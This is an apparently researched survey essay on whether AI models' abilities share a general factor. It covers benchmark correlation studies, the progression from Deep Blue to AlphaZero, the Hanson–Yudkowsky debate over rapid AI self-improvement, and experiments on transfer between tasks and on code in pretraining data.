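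The choice of tests has a similar effect. The ADeLe Team notes that Burnham's benchmarks mostly tested reasoning and mathematics, and argues that such a narrow selection cannot represent everything a model might do. It also objects that a model's place on the ECI depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data.

Its alternative is to rate what each question demands of a model. The researchers defined 18 kinds of demand in advance, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, and rated how much of each a question requires. They then worked out how each model's success falls as each demand rises, and used this to predict results on individual questions. Given one question that a model had answered correctly and one that it had not, the predictions gave the first a higher chance of success 73 to 85% of the time, depending on the model, even for kinds of task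 that were not used to build them.

That helps someone who needs to know whether a model will manage a particular job. It does not show how many abilities models have, because the researchers chose the number 18 themselves, and the 18 abilities could still rise and fall together.

### Mixing models of different ages

The largest problem in reading all these studies is that they put old and new models in one sample. Suppose that two companies each release one model a year, with the following scores for mathematics and coding:

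| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Year one | 20, 22 | 22, 20 |
| Year two | 50, 52 | 52, 50 |
| Year three | 80, 82 | 82, 80 |

The six models average 51 in both skills. If we multiply each model's distance from the average in mathematics by its distance in coding, the products add up to 3,594. The squared distances add up to 3,606 for each skill, so the correlation is 3,594 / 3,606, or about 0.997. But within any single year the correlation is −1, because the model that is better at mathematics is always worse at coding.

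Both figures are correct. A forecaster who expects next year's models to be better at both skills can rely on the 0.997 figure, as long as companies keep developing models the same way. But a customer who wants help with mathematics and picks whichever of this year's models is better at coding will always get the one that is worse at mathematics.

Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, then analysed how much better or worse each model scored than expected for its release date. The correlations between benchmarks were all still positive, averaging 0.71, and the largest component still captured 77% of the variation, down from 90%. When Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size, measured by the number of weights, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about the level found in people. Progress over time and differences in size therefore inflate the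 general factor, but neither accounts for all of it.

Neither analysis corrected for release date and model size at the same time. A company may release a small model on the same day as its best one, and the small one will usually be worse at nearly everything. Models of equal size can be released years apart. Even models with the same size and release date can differ in the quality of their training text or the amount of computing used to train them. The correlation between scores that remains after these corrections is therefore partly the effect of shared inputs, and nobody has shown how large that part is.

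Krakauer also grouped the models by date and analysed their scores on four benchmarks within each period. The largest component accounted for 92% of the variation for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the following six months and 64% for models since September 2024. By then some developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering, and Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialised.

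The last figure is based on only four models. Even if their scores on the four benchmarks were random numbers, the largest component would capture about 60% on average, so 64% is almost no evidence either way. Krakauer acknowledges that four models cannot confirm the pattern. Scores on some of these older benchmarks were also approaching the maximum, and when all the scores are nearly perfect, most of the differences between them are noise.

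Krakauer's evidence for clusters of skills is somewhat better. After he removed the general component from the five-test data, competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic problems with writing short programs (0.53). Most other pairs correlated negatively. Krakauer takes this as a sign of trade-offs between skills, but the general component is close to an average of the five scores, and differences from an average always add up to zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. For five equally weighted tests, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are therefore more informative than the negative ones.

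The general factor is less useful for choosing among the best models than the large percentages suggest. When Ho and colleagues published their results, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. When models are this close in general capability, particular strengths such as Claudiness account for more of the difference between them.

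### Burnham's two worlds

If a large general component remains after all these corrections, it still needs an explanation. Burnham's *deep* and *contingent* worlds are extreme forms of the shared-ability and separate-skills views. In the deep world, developers can improve a model only by raising its one underlying ability. In the contingent world, improving each ability takes completely separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything.

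Progress in AI has been narrow in some cases and broad in others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any person but could do nothing else. Large language models began to beat specialised programs at a wide range of language tasks when they had been trained only to predict the next word.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether one general capability drives them (the deep world) or developers improve many separate skills at once (the contingent world). Suppose that every developer's models improve by 10 points a year on each of twenty benchmarks. Each developer could have run one project that raised all twenty scores, or twenty projects that raised one score each. The scores would be identical either way, and so would the correlations, the principal components and the ECI. Thomson raised the same difficulty about human test scores, but AI developers also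 look at the benchmarks when they choose what to train. Even wholly independent skills would rise together if every company worked on the same list of skills.

Accurate prediction of new scores is also compatible with both the deep world and the contingent world. Kearns left out each of his 19 tasks in turn and predicted the strongest models' results on it from general patterns in the other 18. His predictions had less than half the average squared error of predictions based on model size. He also describes work by Ruan and colleagues, who used scores on seven other benchmarks to forecast results on complex tasks more accurately than forecasts based on model size or computing power. Such forecasts work in the deep world because the new task draws on the same ability, and in the contingent world as long as developers put about as much effort into the new task as into the old ones.

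A case in which developers did not work equally hard on everything could help tell the worlds apart, and Claudiness may be one. Anthropic, which makes Claude, concentrated on coding and on long tasks carried out with software. Burnham reasons that if there were only one ability to raise, Anthropic's models should also have become exceptional at advanced mathematics, and they did not. He regards this as slight evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is slight partly because Claudiness is a relative measure, so work on coding may have improved Claude's mathematics too, but by less than its coding.

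An older result counts against the pure form of the deep world, in which one ability governs every skill and a change to a model therefore can't improve one skill while damaging another. Burnell and colleagues compared models with and without instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of following instructions. The tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). The comparison was not an experiment, since the tuned and untuned models differed in other ways, and few users would notice the decline in text prediction. Still, it shows that some models can be better than others at one skill and worse at another, even in a sample where nearly all skills correlate positively.

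Burnham thinks developers' spending may be stronger evidence. They invest heavily in practice tasks for particular industries, which would be strange if general improvement raised every skill anyway. But he points out that training on those tasks might also generalise very well. And even if most of a skill depended on general ability, paying to train the rest could be worthwhile in a valuable field such as law.

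Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running the test Burnham suggested, on a task no model had been trained for. They adapted three psychological tests for AI models: completing a pattern in a three-by-three grid, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, as one would expect in the deep world.

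The image version of the pattern test correlated with that average at only 0.09, which looks more like the contingent world. With ten models, though, the margin of error runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7. The models were also generally worse with images than with text, so the result may reflect how well they read pictures more than how well they reason. Pattern tests of this type date from the 1930s, so developers may also have trained their models on them.

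Burnham warns that searching published benchmarks in this way could make skills look more separate than they are. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract attention, while a strange new test on which they did as well as expected might go unnoticed.

Training experiments avoid most of these problems. If a researcher trains one of two identical copies of a model on coding and then tests both on mathematics, any difference beyond chance must come from the extra coding practice. The difference should be large in the deep world and close to zero in the contingent world.

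## Chess, Go and the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The history of game-playing programs is easier to interpret than benchmark scores, because the designers published how each program worked and what it learned from. In 1997 the best program could play only chess. By 2017 a single method had mastered chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had been arguing since 2008 about whether broad intelligence comes from one general design or from many separate tools, and they disagreed about what the new programs meant.

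### From Deep Blue to AlphaGo Zero

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), attribute its success partly to a chip built to search chess positions, a complex formula for evaluating them and a database of grandmasters' games. None of the three was useful for any other game.

Traditional chess programs score positions with a formula that adds up features people chose, such as the value of each piece and the safety of the king. They then search for the move that leaves the best score after the opponent's best reply. Suppose a program playing White has found a move that guarantees a score of at least 0.5. If it then finds that Black could answer another move with a reply that leaves White at −1, it can drop that move without checking Black's other replies. Shortcuts like this let Deep Blue's successors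 search far ahead, and these programs soon played much better than any person.

Go programs remained at amateur level. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of legal moves at about 35 in a typical chess position and 250 in a Go position. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Many researchers also doubted that a program could evaluate Go positions well.

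DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks instead of a hand-written formula. Silver and colleagues first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. They improved a copy of it by playing it against earlier versions of itself, then trained another network to predict the winners of those games. During a match, AlphaGo searched ahead, using one network to choose which moves to examine and another to judge the resulting positions. It beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

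AlphaGo still relied on human knowledge. It chose which moves to examine using a network trained to imitate people, which worked better for this than a copy that had become a stronger player through self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a wider variety of promising moves.

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that it began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. During training it rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and it eventually favoured variations that were previously unknown.

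AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score overstates the benefit of dropping human games, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. Two of the design changes each added about 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent because it used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but also learned from human games and used features that people had chosen. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11.

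### How AlphaZero learns

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied a more general version of the method to all three games. AlphaZero has one neural network with two outputs. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Its weights start out random, so at first both outputs are meaningless. Training then repeats four steps:

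1. In each position, AlphaZero searches ahead, using the network to decide which moves to examine and to value the positions they lead to.
2. It chooses a move based on how often the search examined each one, and continues in this way, playing both sides, until the game ends.
3. The rules of the game determine the result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. An algorithm adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its values closer to the actual results.

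The search has to divide its time between moves that look good and moves it has hardly examined. It scores each move by adding the average value found so far to a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the network's probability for the move divided by one plus the number of times the search has visited it. The search then examines the move with the highest score.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B 0.3, and the bonus is a move's probability divided by one plus its number of visits. After six visits to A with an average value of 0.1, A's total is 0.1 + 0.7/7 = 0.2. B, with no visits, has a total of 0 + 0.3/1 = 0.3, so the search tries B. If the network values the position after B at 0.5, B's total rises to 0.5 + 0.3/2 = 0.65, and the search keeps exploring it. By the end, B might have 80% of the visits and A 20%, even though the network initially gave A the higher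 probability.

The retraining step reduces this error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty for large weights

z is the result of the game, v is the value the network gave the position, π is each move's share of the search's visits, and p is the network's probability for that move. If the player to move won (z = 1) and the network had valued the position at 0.2, the squared term is 0.64. The logarithm term is 1.03 for the network's original probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and would fall to 0.50 if they matched the search's shares of 0.2 and 0.8. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the total.

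The next time a similar position comes up, the network will rate B more highly before the search begins. The search then spends less time on A and looks further ahead, and its choices become better training examples for the network. This works because the search finds better moves than the network does alone. Silver and colleagues report that the large AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 when it searched, but only 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move.

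AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. In shogi it beat the champion program, Elmo, by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws, and in Go it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. Training took so little time partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games.

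### What the games shared

Silver and colleagues used the same network design and settings for all three games, except that they adjusted the amount of random exploration to suit the typical number of legal moves in each. They also had to supply each game's rules and a way of representing its board and moves.

The method was not certain to work for chess. The rules of Go are the same everywhere on the board and depend on neighbouring points, which suits the type of network DeepMind used. Chess suits it less well, because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. After AlphaGo Zero appeared, two readers debated this in the comments on a post by Yudkowsky. One expected the method to work for chess with almost no changes, while the other expected conventional programs to beat it by searching faster. The AlphaZero paper came out within two months and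 supported the first reader's prediction.

The sceptic then roughly estimated that AlphaZero had 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish. He guessed that the extra power would add about 240 points to Stockfish's rating, while AlphaZero's match score implies a lead of only about 100. His calculation assumes that Stockfish could make full use of such hardware, which is doubtful. Even a draw with Stockfish would have been impressive for a method that started with no knowledge of chess beyond the rules.

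Only the method carried over between the games. According to the paper, DeepMind trained "a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game," so nothing that AlphaZero learned in chess helped it play Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. AlphaZero is the clearest example of a shared method without transfer. But DeepMind didn't try to reuse a network from one game in another, so the result doesn't rule out that learning chess could help with Go.

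After AlphaGo Zero succeeded at Go, a forecaster could reasonably have expected similar success in chess, provided someone devoted the necessary computing power to it. Deep Blue's victory at chess did not justify a similar forecast about Go, and it was another 19 years before a program beat Lee Sedol.

### Premises of the dispute

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects Hanson and Yudkowsky's blog posts from 2008 and their public debate from 2011. They mainly argued about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it outclassed the rest of the world. Much of that argument depended on how intelligence is put together. Yudkowsky was close to the shared-ability view, while Hanson was close to the separate-skills view.

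Hanson argued from the history of technology. His first premise was that most tools need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" before they become effective. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 how computers could make people more productive. By 1968 Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these tools did not make the team itself extraordinarily productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

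Hanson's second premise was that few innovations help with many things. He also compared human-level AI to a whole economy, because it would have to do nearly every kind of mental work that people are paid for. If an economy had 1,000 equally important tasks and a breakthrough doubled performance on ten of them, average performance would rise by only 1%. He concluded that broad ability would come from accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, and that a better overall design, or *architecture*, would matter much less.

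Yudkowsky argued from human evolution. Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but he thought that most of the difference in ability came from better algorithms. People can design cars even though no part of the brain evolved for that purpose, which suggested to him that a few improvements to a general design had made a huge range of skills possible. He thought that about ten more insights, and perhaps only one or two big ones, might be enough to bring AI to a human level or beyond.

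He also thought that a machine capable of biological research would need a mind that could learn many other jobs, unlike a chess program, which could beat people at chess and do nothing else. He thought human-like performance in only one field like biology would be as odd as an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

Hanson's answer to the evolutionary argument was that the human brain's advantage was a one-time gain that let people accumulate knowledge through culture. The blogger Peter McCluskey later defended this view with evidence from Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Three-year-old children score slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most tests of thinking, and do better only at learning from others.

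Children mature slowly, so a comparison at age three may miss advantages that appear later. The ability to learn from others is also very general, since a child uses it for language, cooking and arithmetic. People may owe most of their skills to accumulated knowledge, as Hanson argues, and still have needed one general improvement to acquire them, as Yudkowsky argues.

### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

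Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero supported his side. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that DeepMind had discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries and had produced a better player. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson believed that the need for this kind of knowledge would prevent AI from making rapid gains in many fields at once. Yudkowsky also noted that a single laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple design, without assembling parts from many other companies. In two years, Go programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to being far better than any human.

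Hanson replied that this was very weak evidence, because his view had always allowed for simple tools that are superhuman at narrow tasks. Computers have long been better than people at sorting lists, for example. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, and he expected human-level AI to need many more. Averaged over all fields, progress still looked slow to him, and he had estimated that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

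Go is also unusually easy to learn without human help, because a program that has the rules can play any number of practice games, and every game has a definite result. But another commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that someone who has never been to China can learn about it only from other people. Some games are also harder to learn through practice alone, and DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II began by learning from human players.

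Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this objection. He granted that Go was a closed system but pointed out that people also use a general ability to learn from one another. He saw no reason why an AI with the right architecture couldn't absorb human knowledge quickly. This is a better reply than the example of Go, because human knowledge could be essential without people having to build it into the machine piece by piece.

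Hanson's reply also had weaknesses. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero replaced complicated tools with a simpler one rather than just adding another to the collection. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, which was the kind of program Hanson's theory describes, built from years of small refinements by many contributors. And if every narrow success counts as just one more tool, then no narrow success can count against his theory. Hanson did say that the complexity of the strongest *broad* systems would be better evidence, but in 2017 the only good example of such a system was the human brain.

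### How later readers scored the debate

A few years after his post on AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky wrote that AI had generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued in the debate, and that "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer". He thought that large language models such as GPT-3 were simpler and more general than either man had expected.

A review from 2023, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, went through the debate looking for predictions that events had since tested. Its overall verdict was slightly in Hanson's favour:

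| Question | Better forecast, according to the review |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky (no) |
| Would AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky (yes), though it counts for little |
| Would AI systems find it easy to share what they had learned? | Hanson (yes) |
| Would improvements to one AI project help others? | Hanson (yes) |
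| Would progress depend heavily on computing power? | Hanson (yes) |
| Would AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Unclear |
| Would simple designs work across many fields? | Unclear |

The reviewer left the last question open partly because he could not find the prediction that Yudkowsky remembered making. In the debate, Yudkowsky said that human-level AI would be able to do many kinds of work, but he did not clearly say that a simple design would be enough. Even by his own account, events went further than he had argued. His forecast was therefore better than Hanson's on this point, but his theory failed to predict how general such simple systems would be.

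Although Hanson was more sceptical of general ability than Yudkowsky, he correctly expected an advance in one AI project to help the others. He thought AI designs would become standardised, as designs in other industries do, while Yudkowsky expected projects to remain too different to share improvements. Most developers have since adopted the *transformer*, the type of network behind language models. It is another example of a shared method, since a better transformer can help with speech and images as well as text.

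The forecasts about computing power are easier to judge. Yudkowsky had estimated that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. The reviewer argues that progress over the following decade depended instead on enormous increases in computing power, though he concedes that better algorithms also mattered.

Readers disagreed with some of the scores. One objected that two language models cannot simply exchange what they know, which is closer to Yudkowsky's prediction. Another agreed that Yudkowsky had done better on this point, because developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. This reader also credited Yudkowsky with expecting general designs and faster progress, but credited Hanson with expecting large projects, huge investment and a heavy dependence on computing power. The reader thought the importance of human knowledge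 favoured Hanson too.

By that assessment, both men were partly wrong about language models. Hanson expected AI to need many specialised parts, but language models learn a broad range of skills with one fairly simple design. He was right that an AI would need to know a great deal, but wrong to think that entering facts by hand, as in the Cyc project, was a promising way to teach it. Yudkowsky correctly expected Cyc to fail, but he underestimated how much successful systems would depend on vast amounts of existing human writing and computing power.

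The review predates the major role of reinforcement learning in training language models, which complicates the conclusion about human knowledge. Models now improve at mathematics and programming by practising on problems with automatically checked answers, much as AlphaZero improved by playing games. But they start from a network trained on human text, so their training is closer to that of the original AlphaGo, which imitated experts before playing against itself.

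## Transfer between tasks inside one network

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, so its results could not show whether learning chess helps with Go. To find out, researchers have to teach one network both tasks, or reuse a network trained on one task for another. Such experiments began with images and video games and now cover language, code and robots. Most find that training on one task helps with similar tasks, but helps less or even hurts as the tasks become less alike.

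### Measuring transfer

Transfer from A to B is a model's performance on B after training on A, minus its performance on B without that training. The result depends on what the comparison model is trained on instead. Suppose a model scores 55% on legal questions, and extra training on code raises its score to 60%. If the same amount of extra training on general text would have raised it to 58%, only 2 of the 5 points come from code specifically. If training on legal documents would have raised it to 70%, code was a poor use of computing time for improving the legal score.

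A fair measure therefore compares models that received equal amounts of training. The 5-point figure is still useful for forecasting how much legal skill will improve as a side effect if a developer trains on code anyway. Someone deciding how to improve legal skill needs the comparison with legal documents.

Making the comparison equal is hard. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), models did worse on language when their training included captioned images. The researchers then trained models on the same captions without the images. The results suggested that a major part of the decline came from the change in the text and in how the training examples were grouped, rather than from learning to see.

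### Gains, losses and forgetting

A network stores everything it learns in one set of weights, so training on one task changes weights that other tasks also use. For example, a network might have a single weight, w, which starts at 0, and an error of (w − 3)² on task A, (w − 2)² on task B and (w + 1)² on task C. Training on A moves w to 3. The error on B falls from 4 to 1, which is positive transfer, while the error on C rises from 1 to 16, which is negative transfer.

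If the network learns B first, w is 2 and its error on B is 0. Training on A then moves w to 3 and raises the error on B to 1. Researchers call this *forgetting*. The same training on A lowers the error on B in a network that has never learned B, but raises it in one that has. Training on A and B together would settle at w = 2.5, with an error of 0.25 on each. This avoids most of the forgetting, but two separate networks could reach an error of 0 on both tasks.

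Real networks have millions or billions of weights, so two tasks can share some and use others separately. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) studied this in networks that recognise images. These networks process an image in a series of layers. The first layer usually learns to detect edges and patches of colour, whatever the images show, while the last is specific to the categories the network tells apart.

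"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" (Yosinski et al., 2014) describes experiments that copied layers from a network trained on one task into a network for another. The copied layers were less useful the more the tasks differed, but even layers from a very different task could work better than random weights. In some cases, the copied layers still improved performance after the whole network had trained on the new task.

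Language models may acquire reusable parts in a similar way. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes networks first trained on sequences generated by simple rules. The skills that improved depended on the kind of sequence, and the researchers traced the improvements to structures formed in the weights.

It became common to reuse image networks, usually ones trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) compared 16 networks on 12 other sets of images. Accuracy on ImageNet correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the other sets when only a new final layer was trained for each set, and at 0.96 when the whole network was retrained. These results seem to fit the shared-ability view, at least for photographs.

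But some techniques that raised accuracy on ImageNet made the network's features much worse for the other datasets. A developer who chose a technique by its ImageNet score alone could have ended up with a network that was less useful for those datasets.

### From one network per game to one network for 604 tasks

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced a DeepMind program that learned to play seven video games from screen pixels. It used the same network design, learning algorithm and settings for every game, except that it looked at every third frame in Space Invaders instead of every fourth, because the lasers blinked at a rate that made them invisible at the usual interval.

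The Atari programs used the same learning method for each game, as AlphaZero did. *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained for one Atari game could not play another well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which improved the algorithm, reports that training took about a week per game on one graphics chip. In 2020, a later program succeeded at 57 games. At a week per game, training on that many would take more than a year on a single chip, because nothing learned in one game shortens the training for the next.

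*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a single DeepMind network with 1.2 billion weights. The researchers converted words, pieces of images, button presses and robot joint movements into sequences of numbers, then trained the network to predict the next word or action. With the same weights, Gato could caption images, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

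Gato reached at least half of an expert program's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. It learned by imitating specialist programs, so for nearly every task a specialist had to be trained first. The result shows that one network can learn hundreds of tasks, but not that learning one task helps with the others.

Training on other tasks may have made Gato worse at Atari. Gato did at least as well as the average person on 23 games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average person on 44. Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training, so having less training on the games could explain some of the gap. Reed and colleagues think a larger network might close it.

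"A Generalist Agent" tested transfer by leaving four tasks out of the training data. It trained smaller versions of Gato on different selections of the remaining data, then gave each a limited number of demonstrations of one of the four tasks and compared it with a network that had no earlier training.

| New task | After training on text and images only | After training on everything |
|---|---|---|
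| Swinging up a pole in a simulation | No benefit | Best result |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Worse than no earlier training | Best result |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Some benefit | Near-perfect, but so was training on that 3D world alone |
| Atari boxing | No benefit | No benefit |

Reed and colleagues suggest that training on captioned photographs helped with the apple task because its 3D world looks fairly natural. Atari boxing looks unlike the other data, and the network with no earlier training seemed to do better at it than any of the pretrained ones.

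The largest gain was on the real robot. The researchers spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one. After training on these and some simulated examples, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained on the task from scratch succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato had already been trained on many examples of a robot stacking red blocks on blue ones, so psychologists would call this near transfer.

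A general model's weakness may also come from how it was trained. *SEAgent* (2025), which describes a system that learns to operate computer programs, first trained one model on several programs at once. This model did worse than models that each specialised in one program. *SEAgent* then trained a single model to imitate the specialists' successful attempts and let it practise on all the programs. The new model outperformed the specialists, so the tasks were compatible.

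Robot developers now rely on transfer because robot data is slow and expensive to collect. *Latent Policy Steering* (2026) describes two common approaches. One is to train a shared network on data from several kinds of robot, with separate output layers for their different movements. The other is to take a model already trained on images and text and fine-tune it on robot data.

### What GPT-3 learned from text

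GPT-3, which OpenAI described two years before Gato, could attempt new tasks without any change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested it with three kinds of prompt. A *zero-shot* prompt contained only an instruction, a *one-shot* prompt added one worked example, and a *few-shot* prompt usually included 10 to 100 examples. Across 42 benchmarks, larger models did better with all three kinds of prompt, and few-shot scores rose fastest with model size.

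*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and that its only task was to predict the next one. This task trains many skills because the text is so varied. Predicting what follows "The capital of Peru is" takes geography, and predicting what follows "17 + 25 =" takes arithmetic. A model that is bad at either will make worse predictions, so training improves both.

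According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), models that got better at predicting the kind of text they had trained on also got better at predicting other kinds, by roughly the same amount. They remained somewhat worse on the unfamiliar text.

It is much less clear how much of this is transfer. GPT-3's ability to translate a sentence into French may come from training on the two languages separately, which would be transfer. But its training text may also have included thousands of translations, in which case it was trained on the task directly. That text runs to hundreds of billions of words, so it is very hard to prove that none of it resembled a test question.

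A model can also answer correctly by recognising a familiar sentence pattern. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) tested this by using the sentence patterns of one topic to ask about another. A model that has learned to connect a pattern with geography might answer "France" when that pattern is used to ask about food in Paris. Accuracy fell when the topic changed, so some of the apparent skill depended on the sentence pattern.

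### A scaling law for transfer

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a way to measure transfer in units of data. They trained networks on English text and fine-tuned them on programs written in Python. They then worked out how much more Python a network of the same size would have needed to do equally well without the English. They called this amount the *effective data transferred*, and found that it followed a simple formula:

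D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning (both in characters) and N is the number of weights in the network. The constants k, α and β come from fitting the formula to the results. For English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. A smaller α means the two kinds of data are closer, and β describes how quickly transfer grows with the size of the network.

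For a network with 40 million weights trained on 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters of transferred data, or 470 times the amount of Python. The paper's graph shows closer to 1,000 times for this case, so the formula is only approximate for a single network. Making the network ten times larger multiplies the transferred data by about 2.4, while using ten times as much Python multiplies it by only 1.5.

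English therefore helps less when there is more Python. At 3 million characters of Python, the transferred data is about 72 times the amount of Python, down from 470 times. If other skills follow the same pattern, transfer will help neglected skills more than those in which developers have already invested heavily.

With enough Python data, the smallest networks that had learned English first ended up worse at Python than networks of the same size that had learned only Python, and more Python did not fix this. Hernandez and colleagues called the effect *ossification*, as if the weights had become too rigid to adapt. They thought better training settings might prevent it, and did not know whether it would also affect large networks.

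They also tried replacing half of the English text with programs in other languages, such as C and Java. By their rough estimate, this mix would give a network the size of GPT-3 the equivalent of 4.1 billion characters of Python training, compared with 370 million from English alone. They had expected a bigger difference, and concluded that Python itself was still much better training data than other programming languages.

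Python already in the English text does not fully explain the transfer. The text probably contained some, and the larger networks behaved as if they had learned from an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. The researchers tested this by adding that much Python. If stray Python had been the whole explanation, the effective amount should have doubled, but it rose 4.5 times. The added Python therefore had the effect of about 3.5 times as much Python, which it could not have had without the English.

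The formula applies only when Python data is scarce, and the experiment covered only one target. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), measured how prediction error changes with the amount of pretraining and fine-tuning, and argued that such work was still rare.

### Adding program code to pretraining

Developers include a lot of code in pretraining, even for models not meant mainly for programming, and many of them believe it improves reasoning in general. In early experiments, it at least did little damage. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reports few losses on tests of reading and comprehension. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), models kept their language skills when up to half of their training data was Python, and some became much better at keeping track of changing situations.

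*To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su et al., 2025) is the most extensive controlled study, with 64 trained models. In one experiment, six models received the same amount of training with different proportions of code. The model trained on a quarter code was best at reasoning in ordinary language, scoring 3.4% higher than the model trained without code. (These percentages are relative, so a 3.4% gain would raise a score of 50 to 51.7.) Reasoning scores held up until code made up three quarters of the data, but the model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the one trained without it.

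Knowledge of the world got worse as the share of code increased, falling by 3.4% when code made up a quarter of the training data and by 31% when it made up three quarters. The loss of text may explain this decline, rather than any harm from code itself, because total training was equal and each additional page of code replaced a page of text that might have contained facts. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) therefore tested code both as a replacement for text and as an addition to it. More code helped with tasks that require highly structured answers, but could harm performance on those that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world.

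The order of training also mattered. Aryabumi and colleagues trained one model on code for the first half of its training, then on text that included a little code. It was 8.8% better at reasoning in ordinary language than a model given the same amount of training on text alone.

The same model also seems to have lost some of its programming ability. A model trained on an even mixture throughout scored 54.5% higher on programming, although it trained on about as much code in total. The most likely reason is that the first model trained on most of its code early and then spent half its training on something else. *When Domains Interact* (2026) finds that training order also matters in reinforcement learning.

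These models had at most 2.8 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading ones. But *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), an analysis of existing models, similarly concluded that ordinary language tasks benefit most when code makes up 15 to 25% of the training data.

The effect may also vary between kinds of reasoning. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), models trained on more code did worse on questions about the physical world and somewhat better on questions about social situations. The researchers suggest that the physical-world results were worse because code contains few descriptions of physical events. They compared only three proportions of code, too few to be confident of the pattern.

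This benefit mostly comes once, which matters for forecasting. Raising the share of code in the training data from zero to a quarter improves reasoning, but raising it from a quarter to a half does not improve it further. Leading developers already include plenty of code. Aryabumi and colleagues note that its share rose from 4.5% in Meta's Llama 2 to 17% in Llama 3. Adding more would probably improve a model's programming without doing much for its legal reasoning, and might reduce its knowledge of law.

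### Other combinations of training data

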